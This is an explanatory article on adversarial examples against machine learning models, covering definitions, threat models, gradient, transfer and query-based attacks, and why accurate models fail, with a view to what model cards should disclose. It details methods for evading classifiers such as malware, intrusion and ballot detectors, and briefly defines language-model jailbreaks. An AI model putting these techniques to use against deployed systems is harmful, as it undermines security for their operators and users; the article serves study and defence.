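# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: what they reveal and what model documentation should say about them

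## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image recognition network from Google, classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted every number in the image up or down by 0.007, in a pattern they had computed from the network. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

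Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Once GoogLeNet has converted those levels to real numbers, 0.007 corresponds to roughly one step between them. Goodfellow added in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets, that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. It exists only in the more precise 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input. The panda is therefore a finding about the network, and nobody could have used that exact picture against a website that accepts image files. The pattern of shifts does not contain a hidden gibbon either. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that it has no structure people can recognise, even when magnified, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

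### The formal definition

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. It computes a score for each class it can recognise, written together as f(x), and outputs the label of the class with the highest score, C(x). GoogLeNet, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes.

The loss, L(f(x), y), is a single number that grows as the score of the correct label y falls. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on a large set of labelled examples. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall as each parameter changed. An attacker who can calculate the gradient with respect to the input learns which way to push each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors used only the sign of that gradient, plus or minus, so every value in the panda image moved by the same amount.

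To judge the finished model, developers hold back some labelled examples and count:

test accuracy = (test inputs for which C(x) = y) / (all test inputs)

This is an average over ordinary inputs, usually from the same source as the training data. Adversarial examples concern a different quantity, the worst result that somebody can find close to a given input. In the usual formal definition, x + δ is an adversarial example for an ordinary input x with correct label y if

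C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation (the list of changes to x), ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a limit fixed in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition in this form and notes that usage varies in the details. Most researchers also require that the model label the original x correctly, while some count any change of label. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the label, so the first condition becomes C(x + δ) = y\*, where y\* is the class the attacker wants (the notation is from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). The panda attack was untargeted. The procedure only increased the loss on the correct label, and the model happened to output "gibbon".

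The definition assumes that a change within the limit ε cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, so y is still the right answer for x + δ. Without a limit, an attacker could paste in a photograph of a real gibbon, and the result would count as an adversarial example even though the model labelled it correctly.

Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example need not be imperceptible, and that machines and people need not disagree about it, though people often read these conditions into the definition. The distinction mattered to them because they wanted to know whether such images affect people too. They built perturbations that fooled a set of ten vision networks and were large enough to see on a screen (32 or 40 of the 255 brightness steps, depending on the test), then showed the images to 38 volunteers for about a fifteenth of a second each. The perturbations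 influenced which of two labels the volunteers chose, although people with unlimited time still recognise the original object.

An attacker who can change an input by up to ε has good reason to use the full amount, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A related misreading is that attackers always make the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace this misreading to early research that measured the smallest change needed.

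### Two ways to measure a change

The definition doesn't specify how to measure ‖δ‖, and the choice matters. The two most common measures are L-infinity, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose we compare two perturbations of an image with only three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1.

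| Change to the three pixels | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| +0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | √(3 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.052 |

The second change is smaller when measured by L-infinity, but the first is smaller when measured by L2. An L-infinity limit of ε = 0.035 would permit only the second change, while an L2 limit of 0.051 would permit only the first. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to 0.05" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

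The gap between L-infinity and L2 size widens with the size of the image. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and shifting each of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of 0.28. L-infinity suits attacks that change every pixel slightly, as the panda attack did. Researchers interested in attacks that make large changes to a few pixels tend to use other measures, such as L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

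A typical limit in research on images is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets each pixel value change by at most eight of its 255 brightness steps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call robustness to such bounded changes a "toy" problem and report that it is still largely unsolved after more than a decade of work. Carlini and his co-authors concede that few real attackers would respect such a limit, but argue that testing under it is useful because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A model that passes may still fail when an image is rotated or a sticker is added.

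### The threat model

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal and the conditions of the attack. A threat model defines both by stating what the attacker wants, knows, and may change, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

An attacker may want to cause only one kind of error. With a program that detects malware (harmful software), attackers want a malicious file to pass as harmless, and few would bother to make a harmless file look malicious. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) assumed an attacker who wants the malicious file to look as harmless as possible, because the defender could stop one who only just gets past the detector by moving the decision threshold a little.

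A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the type of model but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker of an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it learned from. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, in line with a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 and cryptographers have followed since, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that holds against white-box attackers should also hold against black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

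The allowed change can be limited in ways other than by a number of brightness steps. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense. In the PDF files that Biggio and Corona's group studied, an attacker could add content but could not feasibly remove any.

The number of attempts gets less attention than the other parts, but it may matter as much for systems in use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A limit of ten queries per user would block many such attacks from a single account, but a limit of ten thousand would hardly hinder them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025)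 likewise defines an attacker partly by computational effort, along with knowledge and constraints.

In the panda example's threat model, the attackers wanted any wrong label, knew everything about the network, could change each pixel value by up to 0.007, and needed one try. The result applies only to GoogLeNet under those conditions. Claims about defences are limited in the same way. If a developer claims that a model resists L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack with small L-infinity changes that exceed this L2 limit may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as breaking the defence.

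Language models fit this scheme badly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The prompt doesn't have to stay close to an original input, because the developer wants no harmful output whatever the input is. Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition, so the success condition is as loose as the limit on changes. Only the broad definition of an adversarial example, an input deliberately chosen to produce a wrong or unwanted output, applies to language models. A written threat model is therefore more necessary for them, because no standard ε can replace it.

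### Other attacks on machine learning

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal and what the attacker controls. Adversarial examples belong to evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. In privacy attacks, the attacker queries a trained model to learn about its training data, for example whether it included a particular person's medical record. The taxonomy also classifies model theft, or "model extraction", as a privacy attack, in which the attacker tries to recover the model's architecture or parameters. What follows covers evasion and its counterparts for language models.

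### Where the idea came from

The weakness is older than deep learning, and spammers were exploiting it before most researchers took an interest. Early spam filters were often linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, analysed these tactics formally and showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a message past such a filter while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work. Others choose different starting points. Rando and colleagues cite John Graham-Cumming's work on spam from the same year, and Vassilev and colleagues go back to a 1988 study by Michael Kearns and Ming Li.

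Nonlinear models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, although for some years researchers hoped that their greater complexity would protect them. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the files in their most aggressive attack evaded it. They suspected that the nonlinearity itself was protecting the detector, but the attack had failed because it was suited to linear models. Nobody had yet tried one designed for nonlinear models. The same year, Biggio, Corona and their co-authors, who now included Šrndić and Laskov, tried such an attack. They followed the gradient of the detector's score and easily evaded both nonlinear detectors and small neural networks.

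Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at nearly the same method and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, rather than study security, so they searched for the smallest change that would flip a label, expecting it to visibly alter the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

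### Why this is a matter of transparency

The Szegedy group's experiments also show that a model can have high accuracy and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. One of their small networks misread only 1.64% of the MNIST test digits. It made no errors on its training images, but it misread every one after the researchers altered them by chosen amounts averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. More testing of the usual kind would not have revealed this vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not search at random.

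GoogLeNet had won the 2014 ImageNet contest, the main competition in image recognition at the time. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for only about 6.67% of images, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019). Someone choosing a model by that figure could not have foreseen the gibbon error. Buyers who see only accuracy on clean inputs can even end up choosing the model that is more vulnerable to attack. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is slightly more accurate on clean inputs but fails much faster as attacks grow stronger.

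The weakness is a security problem for whoever runs the model, and also a gap in what everyone else can find out about it. Model cards and system cards could close that gap. A model card is a short, structured document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. A system card is a longer safety report that AI developers publish with a major model.

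## How an attack finds an input that fails

Training searches for parameters that lower the loss, and an attack searches for an input that raises it.

### A linear model in numbers

A linear classifier shows how changes that are negligible one by one can add up. Suppose a model decides whether a small image shows a 3 or a 7. The image has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is either +0.5 or −0.5, and adds up the results to get a score, s. A positive score means "3" and a negative score means "7". The logistic function converts the score into the probability that the image is a 3:

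p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For one picture of a 3, the score is +2, which gives a probability of 88%. An attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but all 1,000 changes lower it:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

The score falls from +2 to −3 and the probability from 88% to 5%, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.01. A change of a little over 0.004 per pixel would have been enough to change the label.

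Now suppose a tester moves each pixel by 0.01 up or down at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift is 0.5 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.16, and a score of +2 stays close to +2. On average, the tester would need to try more than 10^34 random patterns to find one that changes the label. This is why tests with random noise miss the problem, as they did with the Szegedy group's digit network.

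Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that an attacker who can move every input by ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes. The shift from a random perturbation grows only with the square root of n, so the attacker's advantage over chance increases with the size of the image. With equal weights, that advantage is about 32-fold for 1,000 inputs and would be about 518-fold for the 268,203 input values of Google's Inception v3 network.

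The same thing happens with real digits. Goodfellow's group trained a linear model of this kind to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost entirely black and white.

### One step along the gradient

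With a linear model, an attacker can read the harmful direction straight from the weights. A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but close to a given image the gradient of the loss plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow's group used to make the panda picture, takes one step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The attack changes every pixel by the full ε. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker calculates the loss for that label and changes the input in the direction that lowers it.

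The method needs only one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, about as much computation as training once on a single example. In the 2014 experiments, it caused one neural network to misclassify 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Training on images with random noise of up to 0.25 made little difference. Two versions of the digit network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits.

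A single step can also fail to find an input that the model gets wrong. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet when the largest allowed change ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so allowing a change 16 times as large made little difference. The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the original image. Further away, the loss may stop rising, and a method that takes only one step can't adjust its direction.

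### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient as it goes. It became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail. Despite its name, the attacker is climbing the loss. The "descent" is on the loss with its sign reversed. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
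2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

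For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps and trained against attacks with seven steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 120 must therefore stay between 112 and 128. If its random starting value is 117 and the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, it reaches 127 after five steps. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may now point towards a darker pixel. If so, the seventh step brings it back to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 in a single step, with no later steps to adjust it.

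Each PGD step takes about as much computation as one fast gradient sign attack, and the extra computation finds more failures. Mądry's group tested a CIFAR-10 model that they had made more resistant through adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). It classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack within the stated limit, was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. Testing it only with the fast gradient sign method would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

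A failed attack doesn't show that no failing input exists, so a model's true robust accuracy may be lower than the accuracy measured under any attack. To check whether PGD was missing much, Mădry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated, much worse inputs might still exist.

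More steps still find more failures in recent models. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested an experimental CIFAR-10 network designed to resist attacks without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy fell from 79.80% against 10 steps of PGD to 76.10% against 100 steps, with five random starts each. The network sets part of its internal state at random, so the attacker also had to average the gradient over several runs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same study fell from 82.17% on clean images to 0.31% under a version of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

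### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the label they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For a linear model this takes a single division: in the example above, 2 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.004 per pixel. For a neural network it requires a search. In the version that measures size by L2, the attacker minimises

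‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

In Carlini and Wagner's formula, f measures how far the image is from getting the target label. It is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, or zero if the target class scores at least as high as every other class. If the target class scores 3 and the highest other score is 7, f is 4.

The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the search keeps the change tiny but never reaches the target label, and if c is too large, it reaches the label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, narrowing the range each time, and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per image. Running 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware.

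Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On ImageNet, with target labels chosen at random, the average L-infinity size of the change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one and a half brightness steps. The fast gradient sign method reached the chosen label for only 2% of images, however large a change they allowed, because a single step rarely lands on one particular class out of 1,000. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to make Inception v3 misclassify some images. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to whole brightness levels before counting it as a success, so their adversarial examples were valid image files, unlike the panda picture.

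Carlini and Wagner developed an attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded every time. The adversarial examples still existed, but the defence had made the network's gradients so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounded them to zero, which left earlier searches with no direction to follow.

### Attacking a copy

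All these methods need the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. Many developers keep the parameters (often called weights) private and offer only a service that returns answers. An attacker can get around this by making adversarial examples for a different model, because they often transfer from one model to another.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that commercial services could be attacked using only the labels they returned. They collected a small set of handwritten digits, had a service label them, and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradients to create new images in the directions that changed its output most, had the service label these, and retrained the substitute. After a few rounds, they ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sent the resulting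 images to the service.

A model on the MetaMind platform misclassified 84.24% of these images. With a simpler substitute and only 800 queries, the misclassification rate was 96.19% for a model on Amazon's service and 88.94% for one on Google's. These results are now a decade old, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The task was reading digits, each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success. The researchers had also trained the target models through their own accounts, using the services' automatic tools. The models already misclassified about 5–8% of unaltered digits.

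Even an inaccurate substitute could work. In one test, the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute read only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built with it. The substitute could also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer between models trained by different techniques and describes substitutes for targets that included decision trees, which have no gradient. Papernot's group found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the target, which suggests that models trained for the same task share some directions in which changing an input causes errors.

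Withholding a model's weights to stop outsiders from computing the gradient therefore makes the failing inputs harder to find but does not remove them. Papernot's group also tried their attack on a model protected by defensive distillation. The fast gradient sign method had little success when they applied it directly to that model, but it worked when they applied it to an unprotected substitute and used the resulting inputs on the protected model.

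Secrecy can still lower an attacker's success rate considerably. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD. The model's accuracy was 50.0% when they attacked it directly and 64.2% when they built the images on an independently trained copy. Images built on a copy trained only on ordinary images hardly affected the model, leaving its accuracy at 86.0%. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer trained the model may well choose a poor substitute.

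Transfer also failed in most of the tests that Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*. They studied models that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled or blank, a use that developers have proposed but not fully introduced in US elections. At perturbation sizes that people could not notice, five of six transfer attacks caused no errors in one model, and the sixth lowered its accuracy to 94.6%. But three other attacks, which queried the model directly, cut its accuracy to about 50%, so the transfer results did not show that it was secure.

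A transferred attack occasionally does more damage than a direct one. When Habibi and colleagues ran the AutoAttack variant directly on their experimental network, robust accuracy was 76.63%. Images built on a separate ResNet-50, within the same limit, reduced it to 70.59%. The direct attack had evidently missed some inputs on which the network fails, so the higher figure overstates its robustness. Habibi's group acknowledge that stronger attacks might reduce robust accuracy further. A tester with full access to a model has good reason to also try transferred images.

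### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can send enough queries doesn't need a substitute model. In the linear example, brightening one pixel by 0.01 moves the score up or down by 0.005, which reveals the sign of that pixel's weight. After one query for the original image and one for each of the 1,000 pixels, the attacker knows the harmful direction. For Inception v3, the same approach would take more than 268,000 queries for each step of PGD.

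Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the number by changing all the pixels at once. They added a random pattern u to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the label they wanted. After n patterns, the estimate of the gradient is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

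where σ sets the strength of the patterns and P is the probability of the target label. Patterns that raise the probability count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so the harmful direction gradually emerges from the average. The attacker then runs PGD with this estimate in place of the true gradient.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the service returns. Ilyas's group attacked Inception v3 using a random target label for each image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the perturbation.

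| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

If the service reports only its top answer, an attacker normally cannot see the probability of the target label. The researchers therefore started from a picture that already had the target label and gradually moved it towards the original image, keeping the label unchanged. When they had no probabilities at all, they added random noise to the picture many times and used how often the service still returned the target label as a rough substitute for the missing probability. Each estimate took many queries, which explains the jump to 2.7 million.

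Queries also cost money. In 2018 one commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 per image if the service returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. The group also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned only some of its top labels, with scores that were not probabilities.

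Hiding the probabilities is not enough, because later methods have greatly reduced the number of queries that label-only attacks need. Two of the three query attacks that succeeded against the ballot model used labels alone. They search for a direction in which a small change to the image changes the label, without trying to reconstruct the gradient. The third, Square Attack, used probabilities but no gradient estimate. It repaints randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent methods reflects this progress, though many of these methods accept any wrong label, which is an easier goal than the one Ilyas's group set. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) and *GuidedRay* (2026) continue the work on label-only attacks, the second for chosen target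 labels. Query limits help only if the service can link the queries to one attacker, and Papernot and colleagues warn that a group of users could divide the queries among themselves.

### When the input is a record in a table

Almost any small change to an image yields another image, but the columns in a table have fixed meanings that limit how a row can change. A bank customer can't have 2.3 children, and a network connection can't use two protocols at once. An attack that ignores these limits may produce a record that no real system would receive.

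Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) built a testing tool called AURORA, described in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, and applied it to a classifier that detects network intrusions. The classifier used two numbers, the amount of data sent and the longest gap between packets, and two categories, the protocol and the state of the connection. Like many such models, it stored each category as a set of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Its accuracy on 1,000 sample records was 99.3%.

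HopSkipJumpAttack, a query method developed for images, changed the classifier's answer for 81.8% of the records. Almost none of the altered records made sense, and some had values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. After AURORA discounted unrealistic records, the rate fell to 0.12%.

Silva's group then added a correction step that rounded the amount of data to a whole number and kept only one value in each category. With this constraint, HopSkipJumpAttack changed the answer for 42.9% of the records, and none of those successes had to be discounted. A2PM, a method designed for tables, reached 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 records, compared with 196 seconds for the constrained HopSkipJumpAttack. Another image method found no successful attacks because it estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, and the classifier was made of decision trees, whose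 output stays constant over small changes and then jumps.

A tester who uses unsuitable attacks can therefore exaggerate their success by counting the invalid records, or make the classifier look safe by discounting those records without trying a better method. The AURORA tool scores robustness from 0 to 100. For the most effective attacks, it gave the classifier 73 ("robust") with the original image methods and 13 ("not robust") with A2PM and the constrained versions.

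The stricter test checks each category separately, so it could accept a record whose connection state never occurs with its protocol. Silva's group suggests adding rules about such combinations. The test also does not establish whether an intruder could produce network traffic that matches the altered record and still carry out the intrusion.

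## Why accurate models fail on small changes

A successful attack proves that a model fails on at least one input, but it does not show why. Any explanation has to account for three findings from the experiments described so far: random noise of the same size as the attack's change does almost no harm, an input built for one model often fools others, and the models that fail this way score well on ordinary tests. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several explanations that each fit some of the evidence, but none covers every case.

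### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow's group argued that a neural network behaves almost like a linear model close to a given input, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up. This explains well why random noise is harmless and why attacks that take a single step along the gradient succeed. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) later found evidence that supports the premise, as the boundaries between classes curve very little near the data.

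However, a linear model with many inputs need not be fragile. Its fragility depends on how far an attacker can shift the score compared with the ordinary score. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with images of 3,072 values that are either all white (+1) or all black (−1), give or take 0.1 per value. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the values. A white image scores at least 0.9 × 3,072, and an attacker who can shift every value by ε lowers the score by ε × 3,072. The number of values cancels out, and the attack fails for any ε below 0.9. In the 1,000-pixel example, the ordinary image scored only +2 because most of its pixels' contributions offset one another, so a total shift of 5 was enough to make the score negative.

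Linearity also does not explain why separately trained models share harmful directions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that something else determines which directions a network is sensitive to.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

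*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these failures to patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, even one that people would not notice. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each input:

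useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

E is the average over the data. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

Suppose a classifier tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two independent, normally distributed measurements. One describes the animal's outline and averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The other describes a faint texture and averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The texture is weaker but more reliable, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, while the outline's lie only one. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives the outline a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 hardly affects the outline but can move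 a typical cat's texture from +0.1 to −0.1, the average for dogs.

| The classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and texture | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Outline only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas's group trained an ordinary ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10. They took each training image, such as a dog, picked a random class, such as "cat", and perturbed the image until the network labelled it a cat. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, so a person would still see a dog. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 0.009 to each value on a scale from 0 to 1. They then relabelled the image "cat", trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

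In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was relabeled "cat". This is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The researchers ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images, simplified ImageNet |
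|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real cats, so the perturbations cannot have been meaningless noise.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set stripped of non-robust features. Using an adversarially trained network, they took each training image and altered an unrelated image until the two produced nearly the same activity in the network's second-to-last layer. The altered images therefore kept mainly the features that this robust network used. New networks trained on them in the ordinary way classified ordinary images well and also showed considerable resistance to attacks. When the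 researchers repeated the procedure starting from a non-robust network, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. This is strong evidence against blaming the architecture or the training method alone, since both stayed the same while the data changed.

The account also explains transfer. Two models trained on similar data will probably pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. The group trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples built for the ResNet-50.

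### The published objections

The online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019, together with a reply. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations towards "cat" had added faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features. With random targets, the dogs and ships in the pictures no longer predict the label, so a network could learn from even a weak trace. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is a lower limit on what leakage could explain. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper's total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the share is larger than Goh's comparison suggests. On the fixed-target images, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-target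 result of 43.7% is therefore the better evidence, because leakage does not explain it.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might merely be copying the old one, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, which rules out copying the old network's parameters. If the new network copied the old one's features, that is what they had claimed, because copied features could help with ordinary images only if they were useful there.

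Nakkiran's objection damaged the paper's title more than its experiments. Nakkiran built perturbations that pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. These attacks fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD (99.6%), but they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new perturbations, and the resulting network classified just 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. It had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible objects and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. So adversarial examples without useful features also exist, and they are easy to find.

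Nakkiran's own test with PGD also shows how much the attack affects whether a network learns more from the visible objects or from the perturbations. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the new network gave 23.7% of ordinary images the correct label and 40.4% the label that the visible objects in its training images would have taught it. It had evidently relied more on the visible objects. Engstrom's group report the opposite for networks trained on the group's own fixed-target images.

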